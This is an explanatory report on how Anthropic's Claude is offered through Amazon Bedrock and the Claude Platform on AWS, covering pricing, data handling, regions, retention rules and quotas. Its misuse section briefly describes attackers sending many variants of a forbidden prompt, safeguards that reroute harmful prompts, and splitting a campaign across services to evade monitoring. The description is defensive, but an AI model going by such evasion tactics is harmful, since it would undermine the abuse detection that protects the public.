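# Claude on AWS: the Claude Platform on AWS and Amazon Bedrock

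## How Claude is sold and what a cloud platform adds

Claude is a family of large language models, AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text and can write, answer questions, summarise documents and produce code. Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, develops Claude and sells it as a chat assistant and as a service that other companies build into their own software. Amazon also sells Claude through Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business, which rents out computers, storage and software over the internet.

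AWS offers Claude to software developers in two ways. Amazon Bedrock is an AWS service that runs models from several developers, including Claude, on systems that AWS controls. The Claude Platform on AWS is Anthropic's own service, which customers log in to and pay for through AWS. The two companies announced it in April 2026 and made it generally available on 11 May. Developers can also buy access to Claude directly from Anthropic.

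### One request and what it costs

Suppose an insurer wants short summaries of letters from its customers. Its software sends an API (application programming interface) a message containing the text of a letter, an instruction and a credential, which is much like a password. An API is an address where one program can request something from another in a fixed format. The service behind the address checks the credential and passes the text to a data centre.

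There the text becomes tokens, the units that a language model processes. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character. For Claude, a token represents about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*, so a letter of 3,500 characters makes roughly 1,000 tokens. The model then produces its answer, also in tokens, on chips suited to this kind of calculation. Engineers call this step inference, which means running a trained model to answer a request. Training the model is a separate process that takes much longer. On Bedrock, most inference happens on Trainium, a chip that Amazon designs. The answer travels back to the insurer's software, and the service adds the tokens to the insurer's account.

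As of November 2026, an output token costs five times as much as an input token on each of the four main models in Anthropic's *Pricing*. The last column below shows the cost, at these models' prices, of a coding session with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $1.00 |
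| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $0.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | $0.10 | $0.50 | about $0.01 |

Input adds up quickly in a long exchange because the software usually resends the earlier turns with every new one. Anthropic therefore offers prompt caching, which lets customers store the repeated part and reread it at a discount. On Opus 5.5, rereading a stored token costs a twentieth of the normal input price. If 40,000 of the session's 50,000 input tokens come from storage, the input costs just under 5 cents instead of 20.

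These are small sums, but a large company may have hundreds of programs sending requests all day. Somebody has to decide which programs may use the model, record what they did, pay for their use, and take responsibility for the contents of the letters. None of that work requires running the model, so one company can run Claude while another handles the logins and invoices.

### Why buy through a cloud provider

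A company that keeps most of its software on AWS has already dealt with these chores. It has a login system for its staff and programs, a log its security team knows how to read, a monthly bill its finance department expects, and a contract its lawyers have approved. A new supplier usually means another of each. This hardly matters to a two-person start-up, but it can delay a bank's purchase for months, even after the engineers have chosen the supplier.

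The login system on AWS is Identity and Access Management, or IAM. An administrator writes policies that define who may do what. AWS checks every request against those policies and denies any request that no policy allows. For example, a company can let a program send Claude one request at a time but block it from submitting large batches. *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic's developer documentation for the service, includes a ready-made policy that does this.

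CloudTrail logs who or what took an action in an AWS account, which resource it affected, and when. Every AWS customer can view the past 90 days of administrative actions for free. If an employee creates a new Claude workspace, for example, the security team can later look up who created it.

On the Claude Platform on AWS, CloudTrail records administrative actions, such as creating a workspace, by default. Anthropic explains in its documentation that a customer must turn on logging for individual requests to the model and pay AWS extra for it. AWS advertises "one audit trail", with activity going straight into CloudTrail, but the default log is less complete than that suggests.

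Anthropic sells the Claude Platform on AWS through AWS Marketplace, the AWS shop for other companies' products. The charge appears on the customer's ordinary AWS bill. The customer pays AWS, which then pays Anthropic. Anthropic calculates what the customer's tokens cost in dollars, converts the sum into units worth one cent each, and reports the number of units to AWS every hour. The Opus 5.5 session above would come to 50 units, within a single line on a bill that also covers the customer's storage and databases. Marketplace purchases can also count towards an amount the customer has promised to spend with AWS.

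The promise is weakest on contracts. AWS tells buyers that they can agree standard terms once and apply them to thousands of Marketplace products, which would reduce legal review. But AWS is describing its own marketplace, and it commissioned the study of savings it cites from Forrester Consulting, which reported results for a composite company built from interviews. For Claude, the benefit depends on the service. AWS says that the Claude Platform on AWS removes the need for a separate contract, but customers must accept Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy to finish signing up. A company that has only used Claude on Bedrock may never have agreed to either document, so its lawyers may have new terms to review even if its finance department has no new supplier to pay.

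### Where the data goes and who answers for it

The insurer's letters contain names, addresses and perhaps medical details. Before the insurer sends them anywhere, its compliance staff will want to know where the text goes and which company is responsible for it. AWS and Anthropic use three easily confused terms to answer these questions.

AWS's *Global infrastructure* defines a region as a physical location with several groups of data centres, where each group has its own buildings, power and network connections. AWS had 39 regions in September 2026. A German hospital might choose the Frankfurt region so that its patient records stay in Germany.

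With Claude, though, choosing a region does not always determine where the model runs. A customer of the Claude Platform on AWS can set up a workspace in Frankfurt and reach it through a Frankfurt address, but the service has only two settings for where inference runs, the United States or anywhere in the world, so the hospital could not use it to keep inference in Germany.

A data processor is a company, such as a payroll firm, that handles a customer's data on the customer's behalf and answers for it by contract. On Bedrock the processor is AWS, which promises not to share the data with Anthropic or anyone else. On the Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles the prompts and answers, while AWS handles the information it needs for logins and billing. This division probably explains why AWS's comparison of the services lists both companies as processors for the Claude Platform on AWS, while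 Anthropic's equivalent table, which covers only inference data, lists Anthropic alone.

The AWS security boundary covers the systems that AWS operates and secures. If the insurer sends a letter to Claude on Bedrock, the letter, the inference and the summary all stay inside the boundary, as Anthropic's *Claude on AWS* confirms. The text leaves the boundary if the insurer uses the Claude Platform on AWS instead, as AWS (2026) stated in its launch notice.

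Anthropic uses AWS infrastructure to run the Claude Platform on AWS, at least for workspaces created since 18 September 2026. For older workspaces, it reserves the right to process data elsewhere. The AWS FAQ is less reassuring, because it has customers authorise the transfer of their data to "a location of Anthropic's choosing". The two descriptions do not match perfectly, but they are compatible if this boundary marks who controls a system rather than where its machines are, because Anthropic can rent machines from AWS and still control what happens on them.

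Auditors also examine who controls a service. AWS excludes the Claude Platform on AWS from its compliance programmes and audit reports, and leaves customers to check whether the service meets their legal obligations. The insurer could not rely on AWS's certificates for it, even if the service ran in a building AWS owns.

### The three routes

An AWS customer who wants to build software on Claude can therefore buy it in three ways:

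- From Anthropic directly. Anthropic runs the service, and the customer opens an account with Anthropic and pays it.
- On Amazon Bedrock. AWS runs the service and bills for it like any other AWS product.
- Through the Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic runs the service, while AWS checks logins and collects the money.

| Route | Runs the model | Checks the login | Sends the bill | Handles prompts and answers |
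|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic directly | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS | AWS, through AWS Marketplace | Anthropic |

Who runs the service also affects when customers get new features. In its May 2026 launch post, *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic promised customers on that platform new features on the same day that direct customers get them. Bedrock adds features on its own schedule.

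The product names are easy to confuse, especially because AWS Marketplace also carries a fourth product, Claude Enterprise. It is a company-wide plan for the chat assistant, which employees use directly. A company that wants to build Claude into its own software needs an API instead. For developers, the Marketplace has AWS's *Claude Platform* listing, which names Anthropic as the seller.

### The partnership up to early 2026

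Anthropic began renting computing from AWS in 2021, before AWS sold any of Anthropic's products, and announced its support for Bedrock in April 2023. That September, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic for a minority stake. As part of the deal, Anthropic made AWS its primary cloud provider, agreed to build its future models on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, and committed to offering later generations of Claude on Bedrock. The Los Angeles Times, in *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in AI startup Anthropic* (2023), reported that Claude was already on Bedrock by then, though Bedrock was still in early release.

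Before the new agreement of April 2026, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, twice the maximum under the 2023 deal. The two companies had also built Project Rainier, a computing cluster with nearly half a million Trainium2 chips. Amazon said it was the largest AI cluster in the world when it launched. By April 2026, Anthropic was training and serving Claude on more than a million Trainium2 chips.

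Anthropic worked closely with AWS, though Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure also sold Claude. AWS customers could get Claude's models on Bedrock, but anyone who wanted Anthropic's full set of developer tools had to open a separate account with Anthropic, with its own keys and invoice.

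## The April 2026 announcement and the figure of 100,000 customers

On 20 April 2026, the two companies announced a way to avoid that second account. Anthropic said the full Claude Platform would be available inside AWS, with "same account, same controls, same billing" and no new credentials or contracts. Amazon presented it as an addition to Bedrock and said customers could choose whichever service met their needs.

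The platform was one of three parts of a larger deal. Anthropic also committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS technologies over ten years and secured up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, which is measured by the electricity the machines draw. Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic that day and said it might invest up to $20 billion more, depending on commercial milestones.

Neither company explained in its statement who would run the new service or where customers' data would go. Anthropic wrote that the platform would be available "directly within AWS" and would meet organisations' existing compliance requirements. A compliance officer could easily have concluded that AWS would handle the data, as it does on Bedrock. Three weeks later, AWS clarified in its launch notice that it would not handle the data.

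### Available or coming soon?

The two statements also left readers unsure whether the platform already existed. Amazon's short opening summary listed "Anthropic's Claude Platform available on AWS" among the news. Further down, Amazon wrote that customers "will be able to" use Anthropic's console from within AWS, then switched back to the present tense in the next sentence.

Reports differed on the platform's status. Chowdhry (2026), in *Anthropic*, wrote the next day that the platform "will now be fully integrated within AWS", which sounds like a finished product. IT Brief Australia's *Anthropic expands Amazon tie-up in USD $5 billion deal* (2026) mentioned neither a launch date nor a test stage. Ticong (2026), in *Amazon Deepens Anthropic Partnership, Eyeing Up to $25B as Claude Demand Surges*, correctly reported that the service was in private beta, meaning only selected customers could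 use it while the companies finished the work.

Anthropic amended its page on 21 April "to clarify Claude Platform on AWS is coming soon", according to a note at the bottom. In the paragraph about the platform, Anthropic now tells interested customers to ask their account team for access. Amazon's page has no such note.

A week after the announcement, buyers still lacked much of the information they needed to plan a move. *Claude Platform on AWS Has Been Announced* (2026), by Classmethod, a Japanese reseller of Anthropic's products, describes what was known on 27 April. An Anthropic employee had confirmed on 21 April that the service was in preview. AWS had since published a product page listing general availability as "Coming Soon", but neither company had announced a price. Classmethod also wanted to know whether requests would travel over the public internet, how many requests a customer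 could send, and which company would provide support during an outage.

Classmethod worked from a list of Claude features that Bedrock lacked, including web search, code execution, file storage and managed agents, and suggested that the new service would offer them. When the service launched, AWS named every feature on that list except memory, which lets Claude keep notes between sessions.

General availability came on 11 May, three weeks after the announcement. The service was now available in 17 AWS regions, and customers could sign up without asking an account team for access. (AWS's notice has 18 entries, but Melbourne appears twice.) Anthropic's launch post listed Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 as the available models. The service as a whole was generally available, but AWS still marked five of its tools as beta, including managed agents and file storage.

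Anthropic published comments from early customers on launch day, so these companies must have used the service during the private beta. An engineer at OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models through one service, reported consistent uptime and speed. Anthropic chose the comments for a launch post and did not say how many companies had taken part in the beta.

### Who counts as a customer

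Both companies also said in the April announcement how many AWS customers Claude already had. According to Anthropic, over 100,000 customers "now run Claude on Amazon Bedrock". Amazon wrote that over 100,000 customers run Claude "on AWS", and later in the same statement that over 100,000 organisations run it on Bedrock.

The difference in wording probably did not matter in April. Bedrock was then the only generally available AWS service that let developers send requests to Claude, and Amazon gave the same number for both descriptions. But Amazon also builds Claude into its own products, such as the call-centre service Amazon Connect and the coding tool Kiro. A company could use Claude through one of these products without using Bedrock directly, and Amazon did not say whether it counts such companies. Since May, a count of customers "on AWS" could also include those on the Claude Platform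 on AWS, so any new figure would need a clearer label.

Neither company defined "customer" in its statement, which is a bigger difficulty. Amazon uses "customers" and "organizations" interchangeably, but the two may differ because a large company often keeps separate AWS accounts for different teams. A bank with 40 accounts could appear 40 times in the total if Amazon counted accounts, but would appear once if it counted companies.

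The statements also do not give the period over which customers were counted. "Now run" suggests current use, but it could include any customer who sent a request in the past month, in the past year, or at any time since Claude arrived on Bedrock in 2023.

Amazon may be counting customers generously. In its statement, it says that more than 100,000 customers use Trainium, the chip behind most of Bedrock's inference, and that figure probably includes many Bedrock customers who never chose a chip and may not know which one handled their request. This does not make the Claude figure wrong, but it is a reason to read "customers" as "anyone who has used Claude" until Amazon says otherwise.

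### Earlier and later counts

The two companies had published an earlier count of Claude customers in November 2024, when Amazon announced its second $4 billion investment in Anthropic. Amazon quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that Claude reached "millions of end users across tens of thousands of customers" on Bedrock. In its own statement on the deal, Anthropic referred to tens of thousands of companies. Amodei distinguished customers from end users, so an airline that uses Claude to answer questions on its help page would count as one customer, however many passengers use it.

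AWS gave a figure for Bedrock as a whole in December 2025. More than 100,000 companies were using it for inference, according to the analyst firm theCUBE Research, and the number had more than doubled in a year. In its results of 30 July 2026, Amazon (2026) said that "hundreds of thousands of customers now use Bedrock" and that more had joined in the previous six months than in the first two years after launch. Amazon gave no separate figure for Claude.

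| Date | What the companies counted | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude on Bedrock | Tens of thousands |
| December 2025 | Bedrock, all models | More than 100,000 |
| April 2026 | Claude on Bedrock | Over 100,000 |
| July 2026 | Bedrock, all models | Hundreds of thousands |

The customer figures for Claude in April and for all of Bedrock in December can both be right, even though they match, because Bedrock was growing quickly and "more than 100,000" is only a minimum. If Bedrock had just over 100,000 customers in December and kept doubling every year, it would have had about 130,000 by the announcement, and roughly three-quarters of them would have been using Claude. If it had already reached 150,000 by then, the share would be about two-thirds.

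These estimates are rough and assume that AWS counted customers the same way both times, but the 2024 figures give a similar result. If Bedrock had just over 100,000 customers in December 2025, and that number had more than doubled in a year, it had around 50,000 or fewer at the end of 2024. "Tens of thousands" of those customers, so at least 20,000, were already using Claude. It seems likely that a large share of Bedrock's customers have used Claude at some point.

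That is weaker than saying Claude is their main model. A company that sends 1% of its requests to Claude and the rest to a cheaper model still counts as a Claude customer. In the April statement, Amazon called Claude only "one of the most popular model families" on Bedrock.

### What the number leaves out

Even a well-defined customer count would be a poor guide to spending. According to theCUBE Research, more than 50 organisations had each processed over a trillion tokens on Bedrock by December 2025. A trillion input tokens would cover a billion of the insurer's letters and would cost $2 million at Claude Sonnet 5.5's price, before any discount.

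Those 50 organisations would make up 0.05% of 100,000 customers. If, for illustration, each of them spent $2 million and every other customer spent $100, the 50 would account for about 91% of the spending. Average spending would be about $1,100 per customer, although no customer would have spent that amount. Amazon does not publish the real distribution. But with some customers this large, the total number of customers is a poor guide to Bedrock's income, and losing a few of the biggest would reduce that income far more than losing thousands of small ones.

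The count also does not show how extensively companies use Claude. Lyft and Pfizer, Amazon's two main examples in April, have established uses for it, but each might count the same as a programmer who tested the model for one afternoon. Lyft uses Claude to answer common customer-service questions, and Amazon says this cut the average time to resolve a problem by 87%. Pfizer's scientists use it to search the roughly 20,000 documents that each drug project produces, which Amazon says saves them 16,000 hours a year.

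Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, made a similar point about AI use in general in the July earnings call, which VectorShift transcribed. He described demand as a barbell, with AI labs and a few very successful applications at one end and companies using AI to save money on tasks such as customer service at the other. In the middle are the business systems that companies already run, most of which do not yet use inference widely. Bedrock can therefore have hundreds of thousands of customers even if most of them use it modestly.

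The other problem is that adding Bedrock's customers to Anthropic's direct customers could count the same company twice. A bank, for example, might use Bedrock for work involving customer records and buy Claude directly from Anthropic for its programmers. Claude is also on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, so the same bank could appear on four customer lists.

The May launch created another overlap inside AWS. In its launch post, Anthropic told customers with a negotiated Bedrock discount to speak to their account executive before using the Claude Platform on AWS. It evidently expected some Bedrock customers to try the new service, and many may keep both. If 1,000 customers who already use Claude through Bedrock join the new service, the number of companies using Claude on AWS stays the same.

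### Bedrock's growth in 2026

Amazon's quarterly results give a better idea of activity than the customer count, because they cover tokens and spending. The figures below are for all the models on Bedrock and come from Amazon's first-quarter results, the July release, and the third-quarter results that Amazon (2026) published on 29 October.

| Quarter of 2026 | Tokens | Customer spending |
|---|---|---|
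| First | More than in all prior years combined | Up 170% on the previous quarter |
| Second | No figure in the release | More than in all prior quarters combined |
| Third | Nearly 17 times a year earlier | Fortune 500 companies spent nearly 7 times as much as a year earlier |

Amazon changed its measure each time and never gave an amount in dollars, so the figures are hard to compare across the year. The first two spending figures can be combined, however. If customers spent $100 in the last quarter of 2025, growth of 170% means they spent $270 in the first quarter of 2026. To beat all prior quarters combined, second-quarter spending had to exceed $370 plus whatever customers had spent before the last quarter of 2025.

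So spending on Bedrock more than tripled in six months. After the jump at the start of the year, growth of a little over 37% might have been enough to set the second-quarter record, depending on how much customers had spent in earlier years. Bedrock only launched in 2023, and comparisons with a service's whole history make any young, fast-growing product look more impressive.

Nobody outside Amazon can work out from the third-quarter figures how the average price per token changed, because the token and spending figures cover different customers. Tokens grew 17-fold across everyone on Bedrock, while spending grew sevenfold among the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. If total spending on Bedrock also grew sevenfold, the average token became almost 60% cheaper. That is plausible, since customers can move to cheaper models or reread stored prompts at a discount, but smaller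 customers may have increased their spending faster or more slowly than the Fortune 500.

On the October earnings call, Jassy called Bedrock the fastest-growing multibillion-dollar service in AWS history and said it could become as large as Elastic Compute Cloud, the core AWS service that rents out computers (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). In these statements, Amazon gives no revenue figure for Bedrock more specific than "multibillion-dollar." The comparison with Elastic Compute Cloud is a forecast by the head of the company that sells both services, and it depends on his view that most customers will want several models rather than one.

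Amazon does not break down Bedrock's token or spending figures by model developer, so Claude's use on Bedrock could have grown faster or slower than the total. Claude has also had more competition there as the year has gone on. In July, Amazon listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 beside Claude Opus 5 among the models it had recently added. By October, the additions included GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI and Grok 4.7 from SpaceXAI, as well as four Claude models.

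Bedrock's figures are even less useful for judging the new service. Anthropic runs the Claude Platform on AWS separately, so the platform's tokens should not appear in Bedrock's total. If a customer moved all its Claude requests from Bedrock to the new service, Bedrock's token count would fall even though the customer used Claude just as much. Amazon's July results release, the first to cover the weeks after the launch, did not mention the Claude Platform on AWS.

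## Claude on Amazon Bedrock, run by AWS

On Bedrock, AWS handles every step of the insurer's request, from checking the login to sending the bill. Anthropic supplies the model but does not see the letter.

### One request from start to finish

The insurer's administrator first decides which programs may use Claude. In IAM, the administrator can create a role, a set of permissions that a program takes on temporarily, and limit it to certain Claude models. The program then signs its requests with temporary credentials from that role. It could send a short-lived token instead, but *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* ranks this as the least preferred of three methods.

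The program sends the signed request to an endpoint, a network address in a particular AWS region. AWS checks the role's permissions and rejects the request if they do not cover the chosen model. AWS also rejects the request if the insurer has used up its quota for that minute or has banned data retention and the model requires it.

AWS then passes the letter to a machine running Claude, in the same region or another, depending on how the insurer has set up routing. Claude writes the summary, and AWS sends it back.

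Bedrock sends records of the call to CloudTrail and to CloudWatch, the AWS monitoring service. If the insurer also wants to keep the text of its letters and summaries, it can turn on invocation logging. In *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)*, Anthropic recommends keeping at least the last 30 days of logs so that the customer can investigate misuse. The insurer pays for the tokens through its AWS bill, although Anthropic is formally the seller, according to the analyst firm SemiAnalysis.

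### Two endpoints

Developers can reach Claude through two Bedrock endpoints, bedrock-runtime and bedrock-mantle. Both run on the same engine, Mantle, and cost the same per token, as AWS explains in *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*.

Both endpoints accept Anthropic's Messages API format, which developers also use when they buy from Anthropic directly. A company can therefore move a simple program to Bedrock by changing little more than the address, the credential and the model's name. The bedrock-runtime endpoint also accepts Converse, an AWS format that works with models from several developers, so a company can test Claude against a competitor's model without writing separate code for each.

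| | bedrock-runtime | bedrock-mantle |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts Anthropic's Messages format | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts AWS's Converse format | Yes | No |
| Works with Guardrails, the AWS content filter | Yes | No |
| Separate workspaces for tracking each team's costs | No | Yes |
| Offers Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | No |

AWS recommends bedrock-runtime for new applications, but in July 2026 Anthropic labelled the Converse interface on that endpoint "legacy" and listed bedrock-mantle as the current way to use Claude on Bedrock. A developer who followed Anthropic's label would have built on bedrock-mantle, which now lacks Fable 5.2.

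The two companies also disagree on whether bedrock-mantle supports structured outputs, which force an answer into a fixed format that a program can read. Anthropic lists the feature as available, but AWS says it rejects such requests. Anthropic's list is more recent, so AWS may have added the feature since, but a developer should test it before relying on it.

### Choosing where inference runs

Anthropic lists 27 AWS regions from which customers can call Claude on Bedrock. All 27 offer global routing, in which AWS sends each request to any region that can serve it. Customers can also keep requests within one geography (the United States, Europe, Japan or Australia) or, in some places, within a single region. Regional endpoints cost 10% more than global ones.

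Customers can keep inference within a single region in only seven of the regions on Anthropic's list: Tokyo, Melbourne, Stockholm, Ireland, Northern Virginia, Ohio and Oregon. Frankfurt is not one of them, so the German hospital could use Bedrock to keep its patient records in Europe during inference, but not necessarily in Germany. It should also check where the European option can send requests, because AWS offers that option in London and Zurich, which are outside the European Union.

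The documentation conflicts here too. Anthropic's guide to bedrock-mantle describes global and European routing, but AWS says routing across regions works only on bedrock-runtime, so bedrock-runtime is the safer choice for the hospital.

### AWS's tools and Anthropic's missing ones

AWS provides its own tools to use with the model. Guardrails checks prompts and answers against rules the customer sets, so the insurer could stop a public chatbot from discussing certain subjects. Knowledge Bases searches a customer's documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. With the insurer's policy documents in a knowledge base, Claude could check whether a policy covers the damage described in a letter, even though that policy wasn't in its training data. PrivateLink keeps traffic between the customer's private network and Bedrock off the public internet.

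Bedrock lacks many of the tools that Anthropic offers on its own platform. In late November 2026, Anthropic's web search, code execution and file storage were still missing, as they had been in April. Anthropic's list of missing features also included:

- web page retrieval on Anthropic's servers
- links to images or documents in place of the files themselves
- Agent Skills, which are packaged instructions for particular tasks
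- the connector for MCP, a standard way to link models to outside tools
- Anthropic's interfaces for large batches of requests and for administration.

Customers can replace some of these themselves. For example, Claude on Bedrock can still request a web search, but the insurer's own program has to run the search and send back the results. That gives the insurer more control over what leaves its systems, but also more code to write and maintain.

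Anthropic's managed agents were also on the list, but on 2 December the companies announced a version for Bedrock (Amazon, *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations*, 2026).

New models arrive on Bedrock faster than new tools do. AWS made Claude Fable 5 available on both Bedrock and the Claude Platform on AWS on 9 June 2026. But on Bedrock, AWS initially served it from only two regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm, and opened access gradually, depending on how much each customer already used Bedrock. On the Claude Platform on AWS, customers could use it in North and South America, Europe and Asia Pacific.

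Some Claude models on Bedrock are not open to every customer. In late November, Anthropic listed six Claude models as open to all Bedrock customers. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 were not on the list, and AWS sets the conditions for access to each of them.

### How Claude runs without Anthropic

A trained model consists mainly of weights (numbers set during training) and software that uses them to calculate an answer. It can run without a connection to the company that trained it, so AWS can run its own copy of Claude.

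AWS keeps each developer's models in a separate AWS account that the developer cannot access. Requests to the model stay on AWS's network. AWS does not share prompts and answers with the developer, and it promises in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* not to use them to train models. Customers cannot inspect the machines, but AWS's audit reports cover Bedrock and give them evidence beyond AWS's own statements.

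The separation also protects Anthropic, because anyone who copied the weights could run Claude without paying for it. In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, chief information security officer Amy Herzog names both privacy and protection of the weights as strengths of Mantle.

Before Claude Fable, AWS also said in its explanation of data sharing that Bedrock does not store prompts and answers. This is no longer true of every model.

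### Claude Fable's 30-day rule

Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all prompts and answers for Claude Fable, its most capable generally available line of models. The rule applies on Bedrock, where AWS keeps the data and does not share it with Anthropic. Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are exempt.

Anthropic gives its reasons in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Some misuse is visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. A system that deletes each request immediately would miss the pattern.

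The rule has a commercial cost. Anthropic discusses it on page 49 of the prospectus it filed in October before going public, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, lists data retention as one of several possible reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, along with unpopular Opus models and stronger competition from OpenAI. He does not estimate how much each contributed.

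At first, the rule conflicted with Bedrock's promise. To use Fable 5 in June, customers had to agree to share their data with Anthropic, and AWS warned that the data would leave its security boundary. InfoQ reported in *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) that customers had no alternative setting. The security firm Securosis wrote that AWS "broke that deal" and had reduced Bedrock to Anthropic's own service with fewer features. This criticism was fair for Fable 5's terms, but customers using older Claude models kept their existing protection.

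AWS suspended Fable 5 on 12 June under a US export-control directive, according to AI Radar, a site that summarises AWS announcements. By July, after the model returned, Anthropic was telling Bedrock customers that retained data stays in AWS. On 2 September, AWS removed wording about transferring content to Anthropic from its service terms, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks such changes. AWS now describes only its current practice, so a company that used Fable 5 in June should ask whether Anthropic received any of its data.

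The current rule covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. *Data retention* says AWS keeps their prompts and answers for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* asks for at least 30 days, so AWS can meet both rules only by keeping the data for exactly 30 days. AWS stores the data in the region where inference took place. If the hospital used Fable with European routing, its patients' details could stay in another country for a month.

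Customers must choose a setting called "aws_review" before they can use Fable on Bedrock. AWS then keeps only Fable traffic, even when a project uses both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. A company can write a policy that stops employees from choosing the setting, but they would then need a special exemption to use Fable.

Some early customers still have the original setting, "provider_data_share", which permits AWS to send their data to Anthropic. AWS says it does not share data "today" under either setting, but it recommends the newer one. Early customers have good reason to switch, because the original setting would let AWS share their data if its practice changed.

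Eligible companies can use Fable on Bedrock without any retention until 31 December 2026, generally only for their own internal applications. Anthropic is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that lets companies store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. It developed the system with more than 100 customers, including large banks, many of which found Fable difficult to use under the original rule.

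On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers. AWS's documentation that month still described customer-owned storage on Bedrock as planned. A bank that needs it in January should therefore ask AWS when it will be available.

### Who looks for misuse

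Anthropic's usage policy applies to Claude on Bedrock, but AWS does most of the enforcement because Anthropic cannot read the traffic. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says AWS may use automated checks to find violations of its own rules or a model developer's. AWS can then email the customer for an explanation, and may suspend access if the customer breaks the rules or does not reply. If AWS detects apparent child sexual abuse material in an image, it may block the request, review the image and report it to the authorities.

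AWS watches Fable more closely. It runs automated checks on the stored traffic, and its staff may read anything those checks flag. Elsewhere AWS says it may review any Fable request, so an AWS employee could see confidential material that customers send to the model.

Anthropic can still limit misuse through the model's safeguards. These act on a prompt as it arrives, so nobody at Anthropic has to read it. At launch, if a prompt to Fable 5 looked harmful in areas such as cybersecurity or biology, Opus 4.8 answered instead. AWS's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, worked with Anthropic to strengthen the safeguards before Fable 5 returned to Bedrock.

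Misuse spread over several services is harder to catch. If an attacker sent half of a campaign's requests through Bedrock and half through Anthropic's direct service, AWS and Anthropic would each receive only half of the evidence. AWS does not say on its abuse-detection page whether it tells Anthropic which accounts it has suspended. For models such as Opus 4.8, AWS does not keep the Bedrock half, so an investigator would depend on the customer's own logs.

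Enterprise Frontier Safeguards gives customers a larger part in this work. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that Anthropic's automated systems will send warnings directly to the customer, whose own staff will investigate. This should work well when a criminal has stolen a bank employee's credentials, because the bank also wants to stop the criminal. It offers less protection if the customer itself is misusing the model.

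### Quotas

AWS limits how much each customer can use Claude. On bedrock-mantle, the default limit is 2 million input tokens a minute, according to Anthropic. Customers can ask for up to 5 million input tokens and 500,000 output tokens without extra approval from Anthropic, but larger increases evidently need its approval.

The default quota covers fewer requests than it appears to. According to *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint*, AWS adds the longest answer a request allows to the input before deciding whether to accept the request. If the insurer sends letters of 1,000 tokens and limits each summary to 1,000 tokens, it can submit about 1,000 letters a minute. If it sets no limit, AWS uses the model's maximum. With a maximum of, say, 100,000 tokens, the insurer could reach its quota after 19 letters, even if every summary were short.

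New and small customers may not get the published default limit. Ziva, a start-up, wrote that its limit in May 2026 was 1,000 to 2,000 times lower than that default. It had asked for 10,000 requests a minute. If that was the default, its limit was between 5 and 10 requests a minute.

AWS refused the increase on 5 May because it wanted a "broader usage history", which Ziva could hardly build under such a low limit. Ziva could not ask for a smaller increase because the request form accepted only numbers at or above the default. The next day, AWS support referred Ziva to sales.

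Another customer lost access to a model it was already using. In a Hacker News post, *Claude Opus 4.7 quota suddenly changed to 0 TPM in Bedrock*, the customer quoted AWS support as saying that a system update had set its quota to zero from 1 May 2026. Support said that access can depend on region, payment history and usage patterns. These two accounts don't establish how common such problems are, but they are a reason for a company to check its actual quota before it promises customers a service built on Bedrock.

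### Shortages since 2025

Bedrock's capacity problems go back at least to early 2025. Customers repeatedly received error messages and sometimes waited weeks for computing capacity, according to The Information's *How Six AWS Engineers Rebuilt Bedrock to Challenge Microsoft*. The Decoder, citing 2025 reporting by The Information, wrote that limits on Claude use frustrated customers and that people inside AWS had called the capacity problems a "disaster".

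AWS spokesperson Kate Vorys said the rate limits ensured "fair access" during unprecedented demand and called the suggestion of a capacity shortage false, according to PYMNTS (*Amazon Says AI Rate Limits Are For ‘Fair Access,’ Not Capacity Constraints*).

Internal AWS documents make that denial hard to accept in full. Limits can be a fair way to share a service and also a response to a shortage. The documents described "critical capacity constraints" on Bedrock in the summer of 2025, according to ARPU's *Why Are Epic Games and Other Customers Leaving Amazon for Google?*, which summarises a Business Insider report. Epic Games and Thomson Reuters moved work to Google Cloud, and Amazon lost tens of millions of dollars in revenue.

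AWS has since rebuilt Bedrock around Mantle. On bedrock-mantle, AWS can briefly queue a request until capacity becomes free. This should prevent some errors during short bursts of demand, but it can't make up for a lasting shortage of machines.

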